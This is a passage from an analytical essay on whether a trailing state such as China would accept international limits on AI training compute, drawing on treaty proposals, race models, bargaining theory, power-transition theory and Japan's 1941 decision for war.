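The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps the compute used to train a single model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Runs that further train a model made before the treaty may use no more than 10²³ FLOP.

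According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap could achieve in three years what now takes 27 times as much compute. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap, so a developer could legally match it after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues therefore also restrict research, and above 10²² FLOP they permit only training methods on an approved list.

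Without those restrictions, the cap would limit compute per run equally but leave states free to compete on algorithms, and it is not obvious who would win. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations in AI and estimates how many of them researchers could still have developed under various caps. It concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably do not slow it much in rival states either. This suggests that a trailing state short of chips could compete quite well on algorithms. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that algorithmic progress can still favour the side with more compute. The two views are compatible, because the amount of hardware one innovation required does not show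 how many ideas a country with ten times the chips could test at once.

The height of the cap also matters. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is the same for both countries, but several existing models were trained with more compute than that, and people could go on using them. American developers would keep their better models, while Chinese developers could not legally use enough compute to catch up. Because the treaty also restricts research into better algorithms, the equal compute limit would come close to freezing capability.

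Scher and colleagues nevertheless list as a drawback of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The plan does stop the lead from growing and prevents the United States from turning it into superintelligence. China would gain a lot if it feared a growing American lead or American superintelligence, but if it mainly wanted models as good as America's, it would gain little until the restrictions eased.

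#### A limit on training but not on use

Even if both sides had equal models, the side with more chips could run more copies, and a halt in training would free more chips to do so. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. If it had to stop capability research, it could roughly double its service to customers.

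Both countries could do this, so the ratio of their AI use would follow the ratio of their chips. In the worked example, the slower-growing state could have models as good as the leader's after three years but still run only one copy for every 16 the leader runs. Whether this counts as parity depends on what the two governments fear. If they fear a single extremely capable model, equal models may be enough. If they fear an economy or an army that runs on millions of AI workers, the trailing state would want a limit on chips as well.

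A small security processor built into each AI chip, as Aarne and Petrie propose, could enforce such a limit. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing and restrict what it did in future. One possible use is to guarantee that no state gets too far ahead of the others.

#### A pause with an end date

Finke recommends that a treaty capping training compute last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

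A five-year equal ceiling would last just long enough for the slower-growing state in the example to reach parity, which takes four and a half years. After a five-year freeze, that state's disadvantage would still be 8.3 to 1, instead of the 25 to 1 that racing would have produced, and it would then grow again. For the faster-growing state, the same freeze would delay parity from year 9.5 to year 14.5.

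Finke separates the conditions for raising a cap from the conditions for ending the agreement, a distinction that matters to a trailing state. Scher and colleagues propose a council, including the United States and China, that can act only by consensus. China could therefore veto any increase and keep an equal ceiling in place until it had caught up. Aarne and Petrie also think a mutual veto would give lagging states leverage. A fixed end date would remove most of that leverage, because the trailing state would have to persuade the leader to renew. Finke also warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would use the end of its term to prepare for faster work afterwards, and the country with more chips could prepare more.

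A pause in model development also need not pause the growth of compute. Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, developers stop improving frontier models in 2035, when the models match top human experts, and start again in 2040. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during such a pause. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but after two years it would need only 5.74 months. The capability gap is the same on both dates, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond. These results come from an illustrative model and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a trailing state could gain from a freeze on frontier models if its chip supply kept growing.

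#### A ceiling that only the leader is near

If the two states in the example agreed on an equal ceiling of 1,000 units instead of 100, the leader would not reach it for 3.3 years, and until then the agreement would restrict nobody. The faster-growing state would still benefit, reaching parity after 4.8 years instead of 9.5. For the slower-growing state, the ratio would widen to about 17 to 1 before the leader had to stop, and parity would take 9.4 years. If the treaty lasted five years, the ratio would end at 7.9 to 1, almost exactly where it began.

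A ban on superintelligence can work in the same way. If the limit is just short of superintelligence, the leader can build up to it and keep a wide lead over a rival that is years from reaching it. Scher and colleagues set their thresholds far below that point for safety reasons, because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take. A trailing state would have its own reason to want a low limit, as long as the limit still allowed it to match the leader's existing models.

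## When a limit is worth more to the weaker side than a race

A trailing state may refuse a limit whose terms it likes because it expects to do better by racing. Political scientists and economists study such choices by giving each outcome a value and weighting it by its probability. Applied to AI, this method suggests that falling behind can make one state more willing to accept a deal and its rival less willing.

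### The acceptance condition

Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to the trailing state and losing it is worth 0. The state's choice then depends on five more numbers:

- q is its chance of winning, provided that the race does not end in disaster.
- r is the chance that racing ends in a disaster for both states, such as the loss of human control over a very capable AI system.
- K is the cost of that disaster. If K is 2, the disaster scores −2, so it is much worse than losing.
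- s is the value of second place under a limit that holds.
- d is the chance that the limit fails, perhaps because the leader cheats or withdraws. The trailing state then scores 0, as if it had lost the race.

On average, racing is worth (1 − r)q − rK and the limit is worth (1 − d)s. The trailing state should therefore accept when

(1 − d)s > (1 − r)q − rK.

Both the size of the gap and whether it is growing or shrinking affect q. A state that is six months behind and gaining may have a better chance than one that is three months behind and running out of chips. The kind of limit on offer mostly affects s.

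Each government makes its own estimates of all five numbers, and two governments may disagree about them. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A government that dismissed such fears would set r close to zero.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate China's position. Suppose r is 0.05, K is 2, and s and d are both 0.3. The limit is then worth 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the race is worth 0.95q − 0.1. The trailing state accepts the limit only if q is below about 0.33.

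The leading state wins with probability 1 − q. Suppose it values the limit at 0.57, after allowing for the chance of failure. It accepts only if 0.57 is more than 0.95(1 − q) − 0.1, so q must be above about 0.29.

Both states therefore accept only when q is between 0.29 and 0.33. If q is 0.1, the trailing state wants the deal, but the leader expects about 0.76 from racing and refuses. If q is 0.45, the leader would take the deal, but the trailing state expects about 0.33 from racing and refuses. McGuire's prediction that a wider gap would make Beijing negotiate fits the trailing state's willingness to accept at low q, but a wider gap also gives Washington less reason to sign.

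| Illustrative case | Trailing state accepts if q is | Leading state accepts if q is | Both accept if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, r = 0.05 | Below 0.33 | Above 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| No risk of disaster, r = 0 | Below 0.21 | Above 0.43 | Never |
| Higher risk of disaster, r = 0.15 | Below 0.60 | Any value | Below 0.60 |
| Base case, with the limit worth 0.35 to the trailing state and 0.43 to the leader | Below 0.47 | Above 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

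Raising r from 0.05 to 0.15 affects the outcome far more than changing the gap does. The leader now accepts at any value of q, and the trailing state accepts at any value up to 0.6, a range that should include every state that is behind.

The two states' combined payoffs show why. In the base case, the limit is worth 0.78 to the pair and the race is worth (1 − r) − 2rK, or 0.75, so agreeing gains them only 0.03. When r is 0.15, the race is worth only 0.25 to the pair. Shared danger makes a mutually beneficial deal possible, and the capability gap affects how the two states would have to divide the benefits.

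The last row of the table gives the trailing state better terms at the leader's expense. This shifts the range in which both states accept a limit but doesn't widen it. By the same logic, a very weak state could still get a deal if it were willing to accept almost nothing. With q at 0.1, the leader would want terms worth at least 0.755, which leaves at most 0.025 for the trailing state.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts r at 0.15 and Beijing puts it at zero, Washington accepts a limit whatever the gap, but Beijing accepts one only when q is below 0.21. A deal then does depend on China being far behind and knowing it.

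### Where the example is too simple

The biggest simplification is that s stays at 0.3 however wide the gap is. This is roughly right for an equal ceiling that lasts long enough for the trailing state to catch up, but not for a freeze, which preserves the gap.

Suppose instead that s equals q, so that second place under a freeze is worth as much as the state's chance in a race. With the other numbers unchanged, the trailing state accepts when q is below 0.4. If r is zero, it never accepts, because 0.7q is always less than q. The state therefore signs such a freeze only if it fears disaster, not simply because it is weaker. A freeze could still be worth more than q to a state that expects to lose ground quickly.

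The treatment of failure is also crude. If the limit collapsed and both states went back to the race they would have run anyway, d would drop out of the condition, and the trailing state would accept a q of up to about 0.42. The chance of failure matters only if a failed treaty leaves the trailing state worse off than never having signed, which could happen if the leader cheated for two years before anyone noticed.

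The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing, that the limit removes all risk of disaster, and that r is the same at every gap. Several of the formal models below let r vary with the gap, which matters a great deal.

### Promises that a state cannot bind itself to keep

If a limit is worth more to the two states together than a race, they should be able to find terms that suit both. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* likewise argues that because fighting destroys lives and wealth, some peaceful settlement should leave both sides better off than war would. Fearon then asks why states fight anyway, and two of his answers also apply to arms races.

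One is that each government has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. In the worked example, if the leader puts q at 0.2 and the trailing state puts it at 0.4, both prefer to race, although a deal would suit them both if they agreed that q was 0.31. AI makes such disagreements likely because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI capability is harder to count than planes or missiles.

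Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A government cannot bind its future self, and no court can force a great power to keep a treaty. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift greatly in a short time. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, but its rival knows that the rising state will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. The shift has to be large compared with what the two sides save by agreeing. In the base case above they save only 0.03, so even a modest shift could ruin the deal.

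Different limits require trust from different states. Under an equal ceiling, the leader must stop while its rival catches up, then trust the rival not to exceed the ceiling. A freeze requires the trailing state to trust a leader that keeps its advantage and could resume the race while still ahead. Terms that are fairer to the trailing state therefore tend to require more trust from the leader.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, examines one such bargain, in which the leader pays the trailing state to stop its research. Each new discovery by the leader widens the gap and makes the trailing state less likely ever to catch up. Eventually the leader has nothing to fear and stops paying. The trailing state expects this, so it plans to resume research while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn and plans to stop paying even earlier.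 This reasoning can repeat until the deal fails from the first day. The problem is worst when discoveries come quickly, because the trailing state can then predict when the payments will end. A single large payment also fails, because the trailing state could take the money and keep racing.

If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays constant and the trailing state keeps its ability to return to the race. This ability makes the leader's promise believable. The same reasoning suggests that China should care less about side payments than about keeping its chip factories and research teams in working order while a treaty lasts.

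The leader might also try to show that it would not abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this by adapting earlier games from Fearon and Powell. State A expects to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and State B fears what A will do with it. Before it has the advantage, A tries to signal restraint so that B won't attack, and it later decides whether to exploit its position. A's gain from exploitation depends partly on the signal it sent, so a promise can affect A's choice if breaking it would reduce that gain enough. In practice, it is hard to think of a penalty that would deter a state with a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help states make binding commitments, but that would not help them sign a treaty before such AI exists.

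### What inspection costs the weaker side

Inspection can reduce the chance that a limit fails, because it helps each side catch the other cheating. But in their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that the transparency needed to show compliance can also expose a state to attack. An inspector who confirms the number of missiles in a silo field also learns where the silos are. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two states will keep arming even though both would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off between the world wars, during the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

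The same inspection may harm the weaker side more. A small force is easier to destroy once its rival knows where it is, and a state that cannot match its rival in numbers may rely on secrecy instead. A government may also want to hide its weakness when it bargains. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes earlier work by Andrew Kydd in which states seen as weak tend to arm in private to get better terms.

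Inspection lowers d in the trailing state's acceptance condition but adds a burden, c. Suppose strict inspection cuts d from 0.3 to 0.1. The limit's value to the trailing state rises from 0.21 to 0.27 before subtracting c, so inspection is worthwhile for that state only if c is below 0.06. If c is 0.1, the state accepts only when q is below about 0.28. The leader requires q to be at least 0.29, so no value of q is acceptable to both unless inspection also makes the deal more attractive to the leader.

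Inspectors who counted China's chips could also discover smuggled ones, learn how many Huawei really makes, and find the data centres that an attacker would want to hit. All of this would help Washington enforce its export controls. A Chinese auditor visiting American laboratories, in turn, might learn something about their better models and algorithms. China has fewer such secrets, so inspection is probably riskier for the leader on algorithms and for the trailing state on chips. Security processors like those that Aarne and Petrie propose could reduce the risk for both, if they reported how a chip was used without revealing the program that ran on it.

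Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has worked in the past under those conditions. Their expectation may hold for a secret government project, but it seems less convincing if the companies that sell ordinary AI services also do the most advanced research in the same data centres, which is roughly how the American industry works now.

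### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Many formal models of the AI race start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates the game with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a state's score by 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If neither builds, both score 0. If one builds, it scores 1 and its rival scores −2. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and score −1.

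*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to AI by measuring a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone always loses security, so both states cut safety to a minimum.

The same measure also implies when each state would gain from a mutual limit, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Suppose a freeze reduces the leader's future growth by a and the trailing state's by b. The trailing state gains if ψa is more than b, and the leader gains if ψb is more than a. Neither condition depends on the present gap. Both states gain only if ψ is more than 1 and they give up similar amounts of growth. As in the earlier example of two growth rates, a trailing state wants a freeze because it expects to grow more slowly than the leader.

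*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. One-off games leave out any later chance to punish a state that breaks a deal, so they make agreement look harder than it may be between two governments that will deal with each other for decades.

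Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. They then argue that a race would threaten the survival even of the leading state, because its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the AI, or the AI might concentrate power and destroy the state's political system. If so, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to, a problem that verification could solve.

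Katzke and Futerman think r and K in the acceptance condition are so large that q hardly matters, so a leader and a trailing state should both want a limit. Their argument depends on governments believing all of it. A Chinese leadership that believed in the decisive advantage but not in the loss of control would face something close to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether falling behind makes a state reckless

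A trailing state can try to catch up by taking less care over safety. If it does, the chance of disaster, r, depends on the capability gap between the two states, so treating r as fixed in the worked example was wrong.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, each competitor has a certain capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The one that performs best after that sacrifice always wins. Competitors take the most risk when they are close in capability, and if they are strongly hostile to each other, knowing each other's capabilities can be more dangerous than not knowing.

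Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model by adding luck. The state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to, and a parameter called decisiveness controls how much more likely. When decisiveness is unlimited, their model gives the 2016 results for two states that can see each other's capabilities. Let Δ be the gap in capability and η the enmity between the states, which ranges from just above 0 to 1. Safety ranges from 0, which means certain disaster, to 1, which means no risk. If Δ is smaller than η, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η and the trailing state chooses (1 − η)Δ/η.

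With η at 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the trailing state's is 0.05. The leader has to take risks to stay ahead of a far more reckless rival. If the gap is 0.9, the leader can be completely safe and still win, but if there is no gap, both states abandon safety altogether.

These results reverse the worked example. In this model disaster scores 0 and a safe victory by the rival scores 1 − η, or 0.1 here. Racing is therefore worth nothing to the trailing state at parity, 0.05 at a gap of 0.45 and 0.1 at a gap of 0.9. That state would prefer a limit worth 0.06 to racing at a gap of 0.45, but not at 0.9. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model treaties, so this comparison is an inference from their payoffs, but it depends heavily on r. If a close race is much more dangerous than an uneven one, the closest rivals have the most to gain from a deal.

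It is safer for both states to know the gap between them if luck plays a large part in the race, because a state that finds itself far behind competes less. Knowing can be worse if small leads decide the race, since two states that discover they are close will race harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Washington responded by speeding up. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. One case proves little, but here a rich and capable state raced harder because it thought it was behind.

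*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that an uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. In the model, states learn over time and can wait until they know how to use a technology safely. In each period, a state can hold back, deploy a cautious version or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The model assumes that a disaster is always worse for a state than losing the race.

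A trailing state with almost no chance of winning gives up, and one that does not much mind losing waits until it catches up. The most dangerous trailing state is one that hates losing and has technology good enough to give it a decent chance if it gambles. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance at lower risk, so it takes fewer risks. The leader may also take more risks to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster.

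The models' results differ mainly because they give a trailing state different options. In the 2016 model, it can improve performance only by giving up safety, and the leader usually responds by doing the same. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can wait and learn. If China is half a year behind on AI models, it seems closer to their capable but frustrated state than to their hopeless one, though its chip shortage could change that if the race came to depend mostly on compute.

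Safety research can backfire in this model, because making the technology a little safer can tempt both states to use it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. At a slightly higher risk the trailing state holds back, and above about 20% the leader does too. Support for a limit might therefore weaken if people believed AI was becoming safer, even while it was still dangerous.

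Rendall and colleagues suggest that weakness can also lead to risk because states that are losing ground may be attracted to automated decisions about nuclear weapons. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launches.

### Whether a wider gap helps or hurts agreement

The model in *The IAEA Solution* is the closest to the worked example. Stafford and Trager use the term "Hopeless Laggard" effect for the idea that a big enough gap prevents a race. They find that it holds only when AI advances short of a transformative breakthrough bring fairly small benefits, or when accidents are harmful enough to worry the leader. In other cases, a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect.

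In one of their numerical examples, the trailing state refuses to give up the race if it is one discovery behind. If it is two behind, both states cooperate. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it expects to win anyway. This is the same narrow overlap as in the worked example, but in a model with repeated moves, where each state can punish the other for breaking the deal.

Under this deal, the trailing state stops its research while the leader continues and shares older discoveries along the way, so the limit is not mutual. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of those countries could have built a bomb within years, which gave the superpowers a reason to offer something in return. The model is better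 evidence about when a leader will share discoveries to end a race than about when it will limit its own research.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, finds that a state far behind can be less willing to pause than one at parity or ahead, which seems to contradict the worked example. In its model, two states choose between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, with a 15% chance of disaster if the racing state wins. When each will pause depends on the harm a disaster would do, measured on the same scale as K. When the winner takes everything and the better-placed state is very likely to win, a state at parity will pause alongside its rival if that harm is above about 1.6. For a state that is hopelessly behind, the threshold rises to about 4.2. The leader's threshold falls as its lead grows, until it would pause even if a disaster did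 no harm.

If a disaster counts as a loss of 2, as in the worked example, a trailing state would keep racing while the leader paused if its normal chance of winning was below about 42%. In the same example, the trailing state accepts a limit only when its chance of winning is low. Roussel and colleagues call it "Subversion" when the leader pauses and its rival does not.

Much of the contradiction comes from the difference between signing a limit and keeping it. Their thresholds show whether a state would race while its rival paused, which amounts to cheating. A state with little chance of winning has its best opportunity when its rival pauses. Their equations also imply that both states always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, however large the gap in capability, because pausing removes the risk of disaster and leaves each state's chance of winning unchanged. The weakest states would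 therefore be glad to sign a limit but also the most tempted to break it. Dodge and Hochberg expect roughly this of China, but because of the nature of its government rather than the gap.

The assumption that a pause leaves each side's chances of winning unchanged is strange for a moratorium, since nobody should win while one is in force. Under this assumption, a pause is worth little to a state far behind, much like the freeze considered earlier. If the agreement guaranteed that state a decent second place, or if inspectors could catch it cheating, it would have less reason to race. Roussel and colleagues leave inspection out of the model. They also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, but most of their evidence comes from American polls and from Western researchers and governments, so it shows little about what Beijing believes.

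The models also differ on how the stakes affect cooperation. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier when winning matters less, while Stafford and Trager find cases in which it becomes harder. In Stafford and Trager's example, when the penalty for losing the race falls from 4 to 1, the trailing state will cooperate whatever the size of the gap. The leader never will, because it must fear losing before it will share anything. Both results are plausible, since high stakes make a state more tempted to race alone and also more eager to stop a rival that might win.

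A race can also benefit a state that never wins it. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for what states gain from AI along the way, as well as their beliefs about its costs and about how soon it will arrive. The acceptance condition leaves out these gains and assumes the loser gets nothing. Stafford and Trager find that if ordinary advances are valuable enough, no gap in capability leads to a deal. Even a state with almost no hope of winning would then keep doing research unless the leader shared its discoveries, and a leader that far ahead would rather keep them to itself. However far behind it was, China would therefore be much less willing to accept a limit that stopped it from improving its factories, hospitals and armed forces with AI than one that applied only to the most advanced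 models.

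## Power-transition theory: whether a challenger bargains, waits or fights

The models of AI races mostly limit a trailing state to racing or accepting a deal. Governments can also put off an agreement until they are stronger, or try to stop the leader by force. Political scientists have long studied these choices in cases where one great power was gaining on another, but they disagree about whether the rising power or the leading one is more likely to start a war.

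### Rising challengers and declining leaders

A.F.K. Organski proposed power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured the world as a pyramid, with one dominant nation at the top and the other great powers just below. The dominant nation and its friends arrange international affairs to suit themselves, so a country that becomes powerful later finds that others have already divided the benefits. It resents this, and because it expects to keep growing, it sees little reason to accept second place.

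Organski and Kugler argue in *The War Ledger* (1981) that peace is safest when power is lopsided, that war becomes more likely as the two sides approach equality, and that the weaker side is the more likely aggressor. This contradicts the older balance-of-power theory, in which equality keeps the peace and the stronger side attacks. They trace a nation's power mainly to its population, productivity and government's ability to raise resources. A leading state cannot easily take these away from a rival, though the American export controls are an attempt to slow one source of China's growth.

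Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that a militarily strong but declining state is more likely to start a major war than a rising one. The rising state has good reason to avoid war, because it will be stronger later. The declining state has a reason to fight while it can still win, especially if it expects the decline to be deep and irreversible. Only a clearly superior state would risk war when several great powers might join in, but when there are only two, a state that is level or even slightly behind might risk it, since it has just one rival to beat.

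Copeland also separates military strength from the economic and human resources behind it. A state that has military strength but lacks those resources will expect its decline to be permanent. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), lists similar influences on a declining state, including how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chances of victory.

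### Why a rising state might wait

Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), model a rising state that can challenge a declining one at any time. The declining state resists at first but gives way once its prospects in a war become poor enough. The rising state therefore weighs fighting now against living with the current terms until its rival gives in.

This example uses algebra from *War and Power*, a set of lecture notes. Two states dispute a territory. Time runs from −1 to 1, and the states are equally powerful at time 0. If neither state minds risk, a war that starts at time t gives the rising state an average share of 1/2 + γt/6 of the territory, where γ measures how fast it is gaining. The declining state gives way after time 1 − √(12C/γ), where C is its cost of war. If γ is 0.6 and C is 0.0125, it gives way after time 0.5.

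Suppose that at time −0.5 the rising state holds 42% of the territory. War would give it 45% on average. If it waits until time 0.5, its rival will concede 55% without a fight, and 60% by the end. Waiting is better even if the rising state would suffer no losses in the war. It should also refuse any permanent settlement that gives it less than about 47%, which is more than it has now or could expect to win by fighting.

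A freeze on AI capability resembles the permanent settlement that Kim and Morrow describe in their work on war, because it fixes the terms when the rising state expects them to improve. A trailing state that expects to gain strength would want better terms than its present strength justifies, and the leader might see no reason to grant them.

Over the range of values Kim and Morrow tried, a rising state was generally more willing to fight if it tolerated risk, disliked the present terms, expected war to do it little harm or was growing slowly. Fast growth gave it more reason to wait. They also saw no special significance in parity, since a predictable shift in power should affect a state's demands in the same way whether it brings that state to 70%, 100% or 130% of its rival's strength.

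The results about risk are less certain. *War and Power* shows that a declining state that is more willing to take risks may hold out longer or give way sooner, depending on which of two reasonable formulas describes its preferences.

A state can also wait while it negotiates. In 1915 China drew out its talks over Japan's Twenty-One Demands to gain time for foreign support, and passed off the delay as ordinary custom. Duan's *Power transition in process* suggests that a rising power may accommodate the leader early on to reduce hostility. Beijing could join AI talks or sign a weak limit because it expected to catch up, and an American negotiator would find this hard to tell from a real wish for restraint.

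### Which description fits China

None of these theories is about arms limits, but each has implications for the three positions in which a trailing state might find itself.

| Position of the trailing state | Organski and Kugler | Copeland | Kim and Morrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind but rising | Grows more dangerous as it nears parity, if dissatisfied | Avoids war, while the leader may be tempted to attack | Usually waits for better terms |
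| Behind and falling further | Poses little threat, because it cannot hope to win | May attack early, if it is still strong enough and expects no recovery | Resists at first and concedes later |
| Behind in one technology but rising overall | Behaves like any other rising challenger | Depends on whether the technology will decide overall power | Usually waits, unless the technology reverses its rise |

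A rising state should reject a freeze but might accept an equal ceiling. Copeland's theory and Kim and Morrow's model seem to disagree about a state that is falling further behind, but they could describe different stages of the same decline. The state might be most tempted to use force while it could still work, and become ready to concede only once it no longer could. If so, under McGuire's policy of widening the gap until Beijing negotiates, China would have to pass through the stage when it is most tempted to use force before it was ready to concede.

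China fits the third row best, though its overall rise can be disputed. At market exchange rates, its economy fell from about three-quarters the size of America's in 2021 to less than two-thirds in 2024. Adjusted for price differences, its economy is larger than America's, and China makes nearly a third of the world's manufactured goods. Copeland expects such resources to reassure a state that it can reverse its decline. China's AI models trail America's by about half a year, and it has perhaps a tenth as much compute.

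China's leaders can wait if they think that AI is one important industry among several. But if they think that it will soon determine economic growth and military strength, a widening gap in compute would put them in the second row, however many ships and cars the country builds. Outsiders know much less about these beliefs than about China's stock of chips.

Waiting could even mean letting the United States win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Karl Mueller suggests this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Beijing might let American companies develop AGI at their own expense, obtain the results by espionage and then put them to better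 use. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks economies and armies would need more than a few years to absorb it. That would give a fast follower time to catch up. The follower would have much less time if AI began to improve itself quickly, because a lag of a few months could then become decisive.

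Rendall and colleagues add that China's position may depend on what Americans say about it. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They warn that China may start racing if Americans act on this story, even if it is false.

### The statistical record

Organski and Kugler tested their theory on wars among great powers since 1860. Among the strongest states, major war followed in five of the ten cases in which one country overtook another, and in none of the ten cases without an overtaking. Overtaking therefore looked necessary for a major war but not sufficient. The five cases came from fewer than five wars, because they counted a world war once for each pair of rivals that fought in it.

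Organski had also expected challengers to attack before they caught up, but in the 1980 test the wars came after they had overtaken their rivals. This makes the theory harder to apply to a state that is still behind.

In 1988 Henk Houweling and Jan Siccama extended the test to all the major powers and again found that war tended to follow transitions. Douglas Lemke applied the theory to regional hierarchies, such as South America's, where local powers compete beneath a local leader. This gave him many more cases. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, reviewed forty years of this research and judged that it had made real progress overall, but they were less impressed by its account of when wars begin, who starts them and why a shift in power should cause one. These gaps mean the theory offers little guidance on whether Beijing would fight, wait or agree to limits.

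Kim and Morrow object that a dissatisfied state should win concessions as it grows, so its grievances should never build up into a great war. They add that leaders who foresaw a long and bloody war would avoid it. Kim and Morrow argue that power shifts cause small wars, some of which grow when other powers join in, as Austria's war on Serbia did in 1914.

Dissatisfaction is harder to measure than power. Inferring it from a state's decision to go to war would make it circular as an explanation for the war, so many studies compare alliances instead and count a state as dissatisfied if its allies differ from the leader's. *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) finds that weaker states with dissimilar alliances are more likely to start disputes with the leading power. They are also more likely to do so when that power is fighting a war elsewhere, since the war drains its strength and attention.

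The alliance measure suits China poorly. China has only one formal ally, North Korea, and a count of treaties cannot show whether it objects to export controls or to American bases in Asia. China also trades heavily within the economic order it is assumed to resent. Kim and Morrow found in their statistical work that allies also matter for measuring power. America's lead in compute depends partly on the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, so comparing the United States and China alone would understate that lead.

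The shortage of cases limits every theory in this field. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* tests four explanations against twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It concludes that whether a declining state fights depends on its military strategy. A state that plans for a quick war of movement tends to fight, while one that expects a long war of attrition tends to accept its decline. That is plausible, but twelve cases provide little evidence for choosing among four explanations. The period also ends in 1945, the year the United States built the first nuclear weapons.

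### Japan in 1941

Japan's decision to attack the United States is hard to reconcile with the claim that pressure leads to bargaining. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, Washington froze Japanese assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in stock for about two years, or less if it went to war.

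The naval balance was also shifting against Japan. In 1922 Japan had accepted a smaller battleship fleet than America's, but it left the treaty system in 1936. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%. Japanese planners expected their own fleet to fall from about 70% of the American one in 1941 to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944.

Japan tried to bargain. Prime Minister Konoe asked to meet President Roosevelt. In November his successor's government offered to withdraw from southern Indochina and advance no further in South-East Asia, in return for oil and an end to American support for China. Washington insisted that Japan also leave China, where its army had been fighting since 1937. Tokyo had already set deadlines for the talks, because each month of delay used up oil and left its navy weaker relative to America's. On 1 December Japan's leaders chose war, and within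 a week they attacked Pearl Harbor.

The embargo therefore led Japan both to make an offer and to attack. Japan faced a wide and quickly growing gap, which is McGuire's condition for China to be willing to accept limits, yet it refused the terms it was given. Copeland's theory explains the timing well, but not why Japan would attack a country whose economy was about five times as large as its own. Japanese leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a compromise peace.

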